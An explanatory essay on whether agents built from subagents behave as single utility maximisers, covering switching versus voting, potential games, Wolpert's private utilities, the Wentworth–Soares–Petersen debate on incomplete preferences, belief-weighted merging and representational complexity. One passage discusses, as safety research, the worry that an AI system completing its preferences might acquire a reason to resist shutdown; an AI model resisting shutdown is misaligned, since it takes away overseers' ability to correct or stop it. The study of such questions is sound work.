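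An observer who knows only that a system decides by majority vote can't predict anything about its pairwise choices, even if each member is consistent. Knowing that the system is a committee with vetoes is much more informative, because it rules out circular choices. To make a majority model of a person or a machine equally informative, the observer would have to limit the number of members or what they can want.

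### Switching and voting

loriphos also asked whether a cluster with a switch is equivalent to one that votes. Every switch can be described as a weighted vote. If the charge member takes over below 20 per cent charge, its vote has a weight of 1 in those states and the others have a weight of 0. So a switch is a vote whose weights depend on the state.

The reverse isn't true, because a vote can choose a compromise that is no member's first choice. In the example used for Harsanyi's theorem, one member valued docking at 10 and a long round at 0, the other valued them the other way round, and both valued a short round at 6. A switch between these two members can only dock or make a long round. If they vote by giving each action its value in points, the short round wins with 12. A switch could alternate between docking and a long round, but each member would then get an average of 5 a day instead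 of 6.

Voting by rankings alone can also select the compromise. If both members rank a short round second and a trip to the car wash third, the short round gets 4 points under the points system described above, while docking and the long round get 3 each.

Even when members may only name their favourite action, switching and voting can give different results. Simpkins reports that Zhang, Song and Ballard gave each member a weight equal to the standard deviation of its action values, which measures how much the choice matters to it. They used these weights both for switching, which follows the member with the largest weight, and for voting, which picks the action with the largest total weight. Suppose the charge member values docking at 10 and setting off at 0, while the parcel and punctuality members both value docking at 0 and setting off at 6. The weights are 5, 3 and 3, so switching makes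 the robot dock, but voting sends it out by 6 to 5.

With a fixed set of members, voting is more flexible than switching, but a designer can close the gap by adding members. If a new member's favourite is the short round, a switch can put that member in charge whenever a compromise is best. But with enough extra members, a switch can reproduce any behaviour, so the designer learns very little from the fact that the two arrangements are equivalent in this sense.

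### Members that each control part of the action

Neither arrangement covers a cluster with no arbitrator, in which each member controls part of what the system does. Suppose the robot's wheels and camera share a battery, and one member sets the wheels' power while another sets the camera's. Each can save power or use full power, and their utilities form a prisoner's dilemma.

| Wheels | Camera | Wheel member | Camera member | Sum | Potential |
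|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Save | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Full | Save | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Save | Full | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Full | Full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A member that uses full power gets 5 instead of 3 if the other member saves power, and 1 instead of 0 if the other uses full power. Both therefore use full power and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had saved.

The last column comes from the theory of potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, define a potential game as one with a single function φ that satisfies

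φ(a′, b) − φ(a, b) = u(a′, b) − u(a, b)

for every member, where u is the member's utility, a and a′ are any two of its choices, and b stands for the choices of all the others. In other words, whenever one member changes its choice, φ changes by exactly as much as that member's utility. In the table, φ starts at 0 when both members save. If one switches to full power, its utility rises from 3 to 5, so φ rises to 2. If the other follows, its utility rises from 0 to 1, so φ rises to 3.

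Members of a potential game can't return to an earlier combination of choices by making changes that benefit them, because every such change raises φ. There are only finitely many combinations, so the changes must eventually stop. An observer could correctly predict the behaviour of the wheels and camera by describing them as a single agent that wants to maximise φ. Yet φ is highest for the combination that gives each member 1 and lowest for the one that gives each member 3.

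The pair's choices are consistent, but it acts as if it preferred an option that both members like less than an available alternative, which violates the Pareto condition. No weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights would rank the options this way, so the pair isn't the kind of maximiser that Harsanyi's theorem describes. A cluster can therefore avoid circular preferences and still fail to serve its members.

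### Splitting a game into parts

Some games have no potential. To test a game with two members, suppose the first changes its choice, then the second does, then the first changes back, then the second does. The game has a potential exactly when the gains each member gets from its own moves add up to zero over every such loop. For the wheels and camera, the gains are 2, 1, −1 and −2, which add up to zero. Wentworth's comparison with an electric field depends on the same kind of condition.

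Now suppose the camera member gets 1 if it looks where the robot is going, the wheel member gets 1 if it goes where the camera isn't looking, and each gets −1 if it fails. After each move, the other member gains 2 by changing its choice. The gains around the four-move loop therefore add up to 8, and the two members keep changing their choices indefinitely.

Candogan and colleagues proved that any game with finitely many players and choices can be split into three parts. The potential part contains the gains that a function like φ can account for. The harmonic part contains the gains that form cycles, as in the chase. The nonstrategic part contains whatever a member receives that depends only on the others' choices.

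The circular gains are easy to separate when a cluster has two members with two choices each. Suppose the gains round the loop are 5, 3, −1 and 1, which add up to 8. The circular, or harmonic, part is then an equal gain of 2 at each step. Subtracting it leaves 3, 1, −3 and −1, which add up to zero, as a potential requires. A game with a circular part can still settle down. In this one, neither member can gain by changing its choice after the first two moves round the loop.

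In a purely harmonic game, there is generally no stable combination of definite choices, but if every member chooses at random with equal probabilities, none can do better by changing its own behaviour. Suppose instead that the cluster's game is close to a potential game, with no utility differing by more than 0.1 between the two. Then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no member of the cluster can gain more than 0.2 by changing its choice. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same split to measure how close a game is to having a potential. The measure is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

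Candogan and colleagues associate the potential part with common interests and the harmonic part with conflict. By this standard, the wheels and camera have no conflict, since their game has no harmonic part. The nonstrategic part makes it a dilemma. Averaged over its own two choices, each member gets 4 if the other saves power and 0.5 if the other uses full power. Saving power therefore gives the other member 3.5 more on average, but the member that saves has no reason to take this into account. If the nonstrategic part is subtracted, each member gets −1 when both save and 0.5 when both use full power. A member would get 1 by using full power alone, but the other would then get −0.5, so no outcome is better for both members than both using full power.

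The nonstrategic part does not affect which choices are stable, but it can determine whether those choices are good for the members. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria become its Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no member can do better without another doing worse. Such a change affects what the members receive without changing what they do, so a designer who wants the cluster to act differently has to alter the members' incentives.

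### Choosing the members' goals

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to do this for systems with many learners. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, calls the designer's goal the world utility and each member's goal its private utility. He makes no assumptions about what happens inside the members and looks only at how well their behaviour serves these utilities.

Wolpert's central equation breaks a system's performance into three factors. Members must be good at raising their private utilities. Any choice that raises a member's private utility must also raise the world utility when the others' choices stay the same, and he calls a system with this property factored. Finally, the world utility must be high once no single member can raise it further. If the designer wants to maximise the sum of the two members' utilities, the wheels and camera fail because they aren't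 factored. Each switch to full power benefits the member that makes it but lowers the sum, first from 6 to 5 and then to 2.

A simple remedy is to give every member the world utility as its private utility, which Wolpert calls a team game. This makes the system factored, but if the system is large, its members may have trouble learning. Suppose 100 members each add either 0 or 1 to the world utility, and all still choose at random. The other 99 make the total vary by about 5 from one trial to the next, so a member that switches from 0 to 1 has to detect a gain of 1 amid much larger, unrelated changes.

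Wolpert and Tumer's Wonderful Life utility removes most of this noise. It is the world utility minus what it would have been if the member had taken a fixed action, such as doing nothing. In the example, each member is rewarded only for the 0 or 1 it adds. The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees his town as it would have been without him. The related Aristocrat utility subtracts an average over all the actions the member might have taken.

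The subtracted amount depends only on what the other members do, so it belongs to the nonstrategic part of the game, and the member's incentives are the same as in the team game. The result is a potential game whose potential is the world utility. If the fixed action for the wheels and camera is full power, a member that saves power gets 6 − 5 = 1 if the other saves and 5 − 2 = 3 if it doesn't, while a member that uses full power gets 0 in both cases. Both therefore save power.

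Wolpert reports that private utilities of this kind led to much higher world utility than the team game in many experiments, sometimes by orders of magnitude. He also derives some fairly rare conditions in which they should do badly. The designer must be able to calculate or estimate what would have happened if a member had acted differently, which is easy for a shared battery but may be hard for a firm.

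Good private utilities also can't guarantee the best outcome, because members still change their choices one at a time. Suppose a robot has two arms, each controlled by its own member, and the world utility is 10 if both lift a heavy parcel, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both arms are at rest, a member that lifts alone lowers the world utility from 1 to 0. Neither member has a reason to lift, whether it receives the world utility or its Wonderful Life utility. The parcel therefore stays on the ground unless the two members can change their choices together.

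## Whether the members would merge into one agent

If the members that control the two robot arms agreed to lift the parcel together, they would be taking a small step towards a merger, in which members give up separate control and act on one shared ranking of the options. If capable members always had reason to merge completely, a committee with vetoes would only be temporary, and the view that a good cluster is a single maximiser would eventually prove right.

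### Gains that vetoes turn down

Wentworth's case for committees relied on markets, which he thought nobody could exploit even though they had no utility function. Nate Soares of MIRI disputed this in an exchange with him. Suppose Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms, and an outsider makes two offers. Under the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so they gain nothing. If they accepted both, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob would have the same number of mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob one of the peppers, and both would be better off.

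Wentworth pointed out that this requires a side payment outside the market. Soares answered that traders who value peppers would find a way to make one, and might not even need to. Suppose the next offer will either give Alice a million dollars and cost Bob one dollar, or the reverse, with equal chances. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain almost 500,000 dollars, even if they can never pay each other. Soares concluded that sufficiently capable traders would together behave like one agent whose preferences concern who owns what, not just the total amount of each good.

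### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* credits Soares with changing Wentworth's mind and models the argument with two people, David and John, who share a pizza.

| Pizza | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both like pepperoni better than mushroom. They could therefore sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. Their joint ranking would then be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

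Whether both gain depends on how often each change comes up. Suppose that over 100 evenings, they start with mushroom on 20 evenings and anchovy on 80, and that they get one offer each evening, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. The table shows how many evenings they can expect to end with each pizza, and their average utilities.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David | John |
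|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 10 | 10 | 80 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability ¼ | 0 | 20 | 80 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The plain contract is bad for David because he gives up far more anchovy than he gets. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is that once they have signed, John and David immediately draw lots to decide who loses his veto. In the last row, John's concession turns 10 evenings of mushroom into anchovy, and David's turns an expected 10 evenings of anchovy into pepperoni. The amount of anchovy stays the same, so the net change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them want.

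Suitable probabilities always exist in a case like this. Increasing the chance that John gives up his veto raises the amount of anchovy they can expect, and increasing the chance that David gives up his lowers it. Both effects are continuous, so some combination leaves the expected amount unchanged.

### Why only maximisers would be stable

Preferences are strongly incomplete if they rank B above A but leave a third option, C, unranked against both. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Wherever this pattern occurs, the members can use the same trick. They agree to accept C in place of A with one probability and B in place of C with another, and choose the probabilities so that C comes up as often as before. A then comes up less often and B more often.

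Where the pattern doesn't occur, unranked options behave like equally good ones. Suppose X and Y are unranked against each other, and Z is better than X. Z must be ranked against Y, because otherwise Y would be unranked against both X and Z, which is the pattern. Z can't be worse than Y, because Y would then be better than X. So Z is better than Y. An observer can therefore sort the options into groups whose members are unranked against each other, then put the groups in order and number them to get a utility function.

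Both outcomes of the draw in the pizza contract meet this condition. If David loses his veto, the ranking is complete. If he keeps it, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, and they can share a number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with strongly incomplete preferences has reason to change them, and that only a utility maximiser has no such reason.

The argument for merging has several acknowledged gaps. David and John ignore the future when they consider an offer, but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. This combination makes sense if something else does the planning, such as evolution or a designer who sets the members' preferences in advance. If the members plan for themselves, they may want to accept a pizza they dislike to trade it later. A mushroom pizza, for example, would be valuable if many vegetarians were offering sausage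 pizzas for it, but would lose that value as the time for trading ran out. The contract would then have to specify what to do in every situation, because a fixed ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date. Finally, David and John might expect different offers. There may then be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could also make bets or insure each other.

### Planning ahead without a complete ranking

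The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the missed gain comes from the short-sighted veto, which is only one of the decision rules an agent with incomplete preferences could follow. The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference about when people shut them down, and a system that completed its preferences might acquire a reason to resist shutdown.

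In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen gives an alternative rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, and at each point it may follow any plan that meets two conditions:

- The agent doesn't prefer another available plan to it, or to a plan that it counts as equally good.
- The agent had no better plan open to it at an earlier point.

Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza. One neighbour will swap it for anchovy, and another will swap anchovy, but not mushroom, for pepperoni. With short-sighted vetoes, they are stuck with mushroom. Under Petersen's rule, they compare the three possible results and rule out mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni. They accept the anchovy and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni, so they gain from trading without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

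The second condition matters when the offers come in the reverse order. If David and John start with pepperoni, an agent that may accept any unranked swap could switch to anchovy and then to mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni. Petersen's rule forbids the second swap, because they could have kept the pepperoni.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit this. Petersen proves that agents following the rule are invulnerable, including under uncertainty. If the agent makes a new plan at every step, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but this condition isn't needed if the agent works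 backwards from the choices it will make later.

These theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves lead to dominated choices, but they don't show that the rule is rational. Gustafsson objects to rules that depend on the past in this way. When David and John are choosing between anchovy and mushroom, neither option is better than the other, and he sees no reason why a pepperoni pizza they no longer have should make a difference. Thornley replied in 2025 that this hardly matters to someone building a machine, as long as the machine can make a plan and stick to it. That seems right for a designer, but it leaves open whether a machine that revises its own decision rule would keep this one.

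### How complete the preferences become

An agent that follows Petersen's rule might still come to behave, after many choices, as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen to an agent that knows which choices it may face. He imagines a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but the water was just as acceptable when it started.

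Unexpected options are different. Suppose someone who can't rank pepperoni against mushroom passes up a large pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. If she is then unexpectedly offered a small pepperoni pizza, the rule makes her refuse it, because she could have had the large one. She will now reliably choose mushroom over small pepperoni, although she can't rank them.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many new options appear, the agent's choice always stays open among at least as many options as there are classes, including the best option of each class. With three classes, for example, the rule can never narrow the agent's preferences to a single favourite among the best options of the three classes.

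The theorem doesn't cover the pizza menu. David and John both rank sausage above everything else, so sausage would have to be in the same class as mushroom and in the same class as anchovy. But mushroom and anchovy can't share a class, because they are unranked against each other. The theorem also doesn't cover any other committee whose members agree on a best or a worst option, unless the committee can rank everything. It fits Thornley's design better, because he keeps outcomes with different shutdown times strictly separate.

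Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the first step. The agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, it doesn't matter that nobody could predict which plan it would pick.

Petersen answered that picking an option once doesn't reveal a ranking. Suppose the eater can choose a small pepperoni, large pepperoni or mushroom pizza. She may take mushroom today and large pepperoni another time. An observer might say that she likes these two equally, but then she would always choose a large mushroom pizza over a large pepperoni one, and she might not. Only the description with gaps in her ranking correctly predicts what she might do in every such choice.

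Both arguments seem sound, but they are about different questions. A committee that can foresee its choices and draw lots between plans will settle on a plan that no other plan would improve on for every member. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that any such plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. So while the committee carries out its plan, an observer can describe it as one maximiser. Its preferences are still incomplete in the sense that nothing fixed the weights in advance, and it might choose different weights for a problem it hadn't foreseen.

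Petersen also stressed that his results concern a single agent whose preferences have gaps, and don't require it to have members. He agreed that if someone builds such an agent out of members, collusion between them looks like the first major obstacle. Another commenter thought that having members didn't matter, since a single agent could also notice that it would gain by passing through an option it can't rank against the one it has. David and John do this when they accept the anchovy.

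### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem gives each member a fixed weight, but assumes all the members use the same probabilities. Critch and Russell worked out the case where their probabilities differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

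If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, but no robot with fixed weights would follow it. If Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, the robot would always halve the cake. Outside that range, it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

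The best joint policies instead pick the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂,

where wᵢ is member i's starting weight, Pᵢ is the probability that the member's original beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given its actions, and Eᵢ is the utility that the member now expects from the action. Members whose predictions come true gain influence, and the others lose it. If all the members have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

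In this version of the delivery robot example, the two members start with equal weights. Each member again values its favourite plan (docking or a long round) at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a short round at 6. The parcel member thinks that it rains on 70 per cent of mornings, and the charge member thinks 30 per cent. Rain does not change the value of any plan. The robot checks the weather each morning before choosing a plan.

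| Weather so far | Charge member's weight | Parcel member's weight | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 0.30 | Dock |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.70 | Long round |
| Rain, dry | 0.50 | 0.50 | Short round |
| Rain, rain | 0.16 | 0.84 | Long round |

Before the first morning, each member expects this policy to yield 0.7 × 10 = 7 that day, compared with 6 from a short round. Both members therefore have reason to sign, although they can't both be right about the weather. If it rains on seven of the first ten mornings, the charge member's weight falls to about 3 per cent, and the robot will hardly ever dock for its sake again unless the weather changes for a long time.

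This cluster is still a single agent in one sense. The weights shift according to Bayes' rule, as the money did for the two traders who bet on a coin. The robot therefore acts like one maximiser that isn't sure which member's picture of the world is right. It would care about charge if the charge member's picture were right, and about parcels if the parcel member's were. Different beliefs don't prevent a merger, but they rule out the simplest kind, in which the merged agent has one fixed utility function over outcomes.

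Critch and Russell assume that the members know each other's beliefs when they create the agent, and still disagree. If one member would learn something from hearing another's opinion, they should exchange information before they bet. The policy also works only if the members remain willing to uphold it once the bets are settled.

### What can block a merger

Even when many contracts would benefit everyone, the members have to agree on one. In the pizza example, suppose John gives up his veto for certain. Both he and David are then better off than before if David's chance of losing his own veto is between one eighth and one half, but David wants that chance as low as possible and John wants it as high as possible. If each holds out for his favourite contract, they may both keep their vetoes and miss the gain. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that bargaining can break down and leave a system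 with dominated preferences.

Soares accepted that utility functions alone don't determine the terms, and that members also need some shared idea of what is fair. One candidate rule gives each member a utility halfway between the worst and the best deal it could get. Under this rule, David would lose his veto with a probability of 5/16. One advantage is that multiplying one member's utilities by 10 doesn't change the result. Members could still lie about their preferences, which is one reason Ngo expects coalitions to agree on procedures instead of a shared utility function.

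The members also need a way to enforce the contract. If the draw takes away David's veto, his average utility is 2.5, less than the 2.7 he had before the contract. If it doesn't, John has given up his own veto for nothing, and his average falls from 1.3 to 1.2. Either way, one of them would like to cancel the deal. So would the charge member after a wet week. A designer can solve this for a robot by writing the terms into its arbitrator, but states and firms often have nobody to hold them to an agreement, and one party may become strong enough to ignore it.

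Other members are too simple to negotiate. Wentworth remarked that the pancreas and the thalamus cannot be argued into trading energy with each other at special prices. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, although he thought this had little bearing on highly capable AI. The members of Humphrys's house robot could report how much they stood to lose, but they could not propose a contract. The members of such clusters can merge only if a designer, a training process or evolution combines them.

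Wentworth and Lorell offer a test of their own argument. If the members of a market could gain from further trades, a third party could design the missing contracts and keep a share of the profit. They ask why economists who believe that most real markets have no representative agent haven't become rich by doing this. Writing, selling and enforcing such contracts may cost more than they would bring in. Until somebody measures those costs, the absence of a representative agent in most markets is better evidence that mergers are difficult than that the members have nothing to gain from them.

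## Whether the whole can want something more complex than its parts

A merger gives the members of a cluster one shared goal, but leaves open how complicated that goal can be. loriphos hoped that a cluster could come close to a utility function more complex than any it could represent explicitly. Whether it can depends on what "complex" means, and a utility function can be complex in at least three ways:

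- Its shortest description is long.
- A table listing its value for every outcome is large.
- Finding the best outcome takes a lot of computing.

A utility function can have a large table of values, a long description or a best outcome that is hard to find, and these don't always go together. Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions describe a delivery robot's day, such as whether it delivered each of 20 parcels. The answers can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways, so a table giving the utility of each combination has that many entries. If the utility is the number of parcels delivered, one line describes the whole table and the best outcome is obvious. If the utilities are random numbers, the shortest description is about as long as the table. One line can also describe the length of a route through 100 addresses, but finding the shortest route can take a lot of computing.

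### A limit on descriptions

Suppose a programmer writes a short program for each member's utility function and another for the combination rule. A program that runs the members' programs and passes the results to the rule then computes the utility function of the whole. It is only slightly longer than all the others put together, because it has to mark where each one ends. Therefore

shortest description of the whole ≤ descriptions of the members + description of the rule + a little.

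The whole can be more complex than any single member, since ten members can take ten times as long to describe as one, but it can't be more complex than all the members and the rule together. It can also be much simpler than its members. For example, if one member has a million random utilities and another has the same numbers with opposite signs, their sum is zero everywhere.

Most utility functions therefore cannot belong to any cluster with a short description. Even if every utility must be 0 or 1, there are 2^1,048,576 utility functions over the robot's possible days. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs are a million bits or shorter, so fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these functions can belong to a cluster with a description that short.

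But the limit doesn't apply to tables, which are probably what loriphos meant by explicit representation. A small cluster can have a utility function whose table is enormous. A cluster that keeps learning can also become more complex over time, because what its members learn from the world adds to their descriptions.

### Adding members that see very little

Suppose a customer wants a red jacket or a blue one, but not both. One member of the robot can observe only whether it delivers the red jacket, and another only whether it delivers the blue one. Their utilities are f and g. For the sum to be 1 when exactly one jacket arrives and 0 otherwise, four equations must hold:

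f(yes) + g(no) = 1

f(no) + g(yes) = 1

f(yes) + g(yes) = 0

f(no) + g(no) = 0

The left sides of the first two equations add up to f(yes) + f(no) + g(yes) + g(no), and so do the left sides of the last two. The right sides add up to 2 and 0, so no such f and g exist. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. Weights don't help, because multiplying f by a weight only gives another function of the same variable. The sum can't even rank both good outcomes above both bad ones, because the two pairs always have the same average score.

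A third member that observes both deliveries solves the problem. The first two members each give 1 point if their own jacket arrives, and the third takes away 2 points if both arrive. The total is 1 if exactly one jacket arrives and 0 otherwise, so the cluster wants exactly one jacket even though none of its members does.

Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues studied sums of this kind in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (2009). A weighted goal is a statement with a number attached, and the utility of an outcome is the total of the numbers whose statements are true. They worked out which utility functions a sum can express when each goal may mention only a few variables. The last column below gives the number of weights, including one for a constant, for 20 yes-or-no variables.

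| Variables each goal may mention | What the sum can express | Weights needed at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No interactions | 21 |
| Up to 2 | Any interactions between pairs | 211 |
| Up to 3 | Any interactions among up to three variables | 1,351 |
| Any number | Every utility function | 1,048,576 |

The 211 weights are 1 constant, 20 for single variables and 190 for pairs. They let a cluster rank 1,048,576 outcomes without storing a table. This is the clearest case of what loriphos hoped for, but the cluster can't have just any goal. A sum that can express every utility function may need as many weights as the table has entries.

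The weights are easy to work out from the table if each goal requires all of its variables to be true. The weight for both jackets is the utility of both, minus the utility of each alone, plus the utility of neither, which is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Weights for larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

Some goals with short descriptions need an enormous number of members. Suppose the robot wants an odd number of the 20 answers to be yes. If each member can only want all the answers in some group to be yes, the cluster needs 1,048,575 members, one for every group, because only one set of weights produces this utility function and none of those weights is zero. Uckelman and colleagues prove that even if members can also want some answers to be no, the size of the cluster still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of answers.

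Members that each fail to observe just one of the answers can't produce a useful approximation either. Such a member has the same utility whether that answer is yes or no, but changing the answer switches the number of yeses between odd and even. The member's average utility is therefore the same for odd outcomes as for even ones, and the same is true of any sum of such members' utilities.

A different rule makes the same goal easy. Each of 20 members looks at one answer and is satisfied if it is yes, and the arbitrator checks whether an odd number of members are satisfied. So the goals simple members can have together depend at least as much on the rule as on the members. Majority voting is even more flexible because it can produce any pattern of pairwise choices, but many of those patterns are circular and fit no utility function.

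### A target that no member has

Suppose the parcel member's utility is x, the distance in kilometres that the robot travels, and the charge member's is 2 − x. The parcel member then always wants the robot to go further, while the charge member always wants it to go less far. Their utilities add up to 2 at every distance, so a cluster that maximises the sum has no preference about how far the robot goes. If the arbitrator instead maximises the smaller of the two utilities, the cluster prefers a distance of exactly 1 kilometre, which is a target neither member has.

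| Distance | Parcel member | Charge member | Sum | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The cluster wants to travel exactly 1 kilometre, which neither member wants. This target comes from always giving priority to the worse-off member, so it depends on how each member's utilities are scaled. Tripling the parcel member's utilities moves the target to half a kilometre.

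Taking the larger of several minimums gives a cluster more than one target. For example,

max(min(x, 2 − x), min(x − 3, 5 − x))

has equally high peaks at 1 and 4 kilometres. A robot with this utility function would want to visit either of two customers, although each of its four members just wants x to be as large or as small as possible.

This method is very general. A piecewise linear function consists of flat pieces that join without jumps, like the faces of a cut gem. Ovchinnikov (2018), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proves that every such function can be written as

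f(x) = maxⱼ minᵢ gᵢ(x),

where each g is the linear function that f follows on one of its pieces, and each minimum is over a particular group j of these functions. The variable x can stand for several quantities at once, such as distance, time and charge. Conversely, maximums of minimums of linear functions are always piecewise linear.

To build the groups, Ovchinnikov divides the options into regions in which the order of the linear functions never changes. Each region's group contains every linear function that is at least as high as f throughout the region. The group's minimum equals f there, because the group includes the linear function that f follows in the region. The difficult step is to show that the group's minimum is never higher than f in any other region. The largest of all the groups' minimums therefore equals f everywhere.

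The proof requires the set of options to be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The members must also be linear. The function that is 0 when x is negative and x² when x is positive shows why. Its pieces are 0 and x². The smaller of these is always 0 and the larger is always x², so no combination of maximums and minimums of the pieces produces the function.

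If the rule can also add and subtract, the groups can be small. Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023) prove in *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* that any piecewise linear function of n variables is a weighted sum of maximums, each taken over at most n + 1 linear functions. Some functions need groups of that size. With distance, time and charge as the variables, groups of four are always enough, but the sum may need many of them.

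Piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of options as closely as required. Members that each want more or less of something at a constant rate can therefore together represent almost any continuous goal. But the construction starts with the goal and divides it among the members, so it gives no reason to expect that members with their own goals will arrive at a useful combination. For example, the wheels and camera that shared a battery acted as if they were maximising a function that neither had, and both did worse as a result.

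### Complexity in the switch

Suppose the robot has one member that always wants to dock and another that always wants to set off, and a switch decides which one is in charge in each of 1,048,576 situations. The switch has a separate entry for each situation, so it can produce any pattern of docking and setting off. The robot's behaviour may then take about a million bits to describe, but the switch contains nearly all of them. Anyone who claims that simple members have produced a complex goal therefore needs to count the size of the switch too.

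The rule that the charge member takes over below 20 per cent is much smaller because it contains only one number. If the robot decides every hour whether to dock or set off, it makes 8,760 decisions a year, and a table of the parcels delivered under every possible plan would have 2^8,760 entries. A designer can avoid building this table by simulating a year with each of 100 thresholds and keeping the best one.

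This is the kind of approximation loriphos described, but it doesn't make the robot's goal complex in every sense. "Parcels delivered this year" is a short description, even though its table is huge. The goal also came from the designer's test, as it did in Humphrys's search for reward sizes. The approximation's accuracy depends on the world. If customers order twice as much on Fridays, a fixed threshold may leave the robot at the dock when it is most needed.

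### Old skills and new tasks

Researchers who train learning systems have a practical reason to combine simple members, since an agent that has learned several simple tasks might be able to perform a new one without starting again. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule called generalised policy improvement. Each member is a policy from an earlier task. For every available action, each member reports the reward it would expect on the new task if the cluster took that action and then followed the member's policy forever. The cluster takes the action with the highest value reported by any member:

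π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The rule extends Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem, which covers a single policy. If the values are exact, the cluster does at least as well as its best member from every starting state. If the values are wrong by at most ε, the cluster falls short of its best member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2 points.

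The guarantee holds even though every member assumes that it will be in charge from the next step onwards. In the waiting example, this assumption made the cluster wait forever because the arbitrator added up forecasts that couldn't all come true. Here, the cluster relies on one forecast at a time, and it could always make that forecast come true by leaving the same member in charge. It switches to another member's plan only when that plan looks at least as good. Humphrys's W=Q also follows the member with the highest value, but each member forecasts its own reward. In generalised policy improvement, all the members forecast the same reward, so their forecasts are comparable.

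The cluster can do better than any of its members. Suppose one policy delivers five parcels in the morning and two in the afternoon, and another delivers two in the morning and four in the afternoon. If neither policy's morning work affects the afternoon, the cluster follows the first until noon and the second after that, and delivers nine parcels. The policies deliver seven and six by themselves.

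Evaluating every old policy on every new task would take a lot of work, so Barreto and colleagues separate what a policy does from how much reward it earns. Each member learns successor features, which are forecasts of how much of each relevant thing its policy will produce in total. For example, it might forecast 4 deliveries and 10 kilometres of travel. If the new task gives 3 points per delivery and deducts 0.5 per kilometre, the value is 12 − 5 = 7. If a delivery is later worth only 1 point, the value becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and the member does not need to learn anything new about its policy. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a factory that produces the same goods while their prices change.

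A fixed set of members can therefore serve infinitely many goals, including ones that none of them learned in training. But each new goal comes from outside the cluster, as a list of weights. The guarantee that the cluster will do at least as well as its best member may also be of little use. If the new customer lives on the fifth floor and no old policy ever uses the lift, every member may assign a value of zero to every action.

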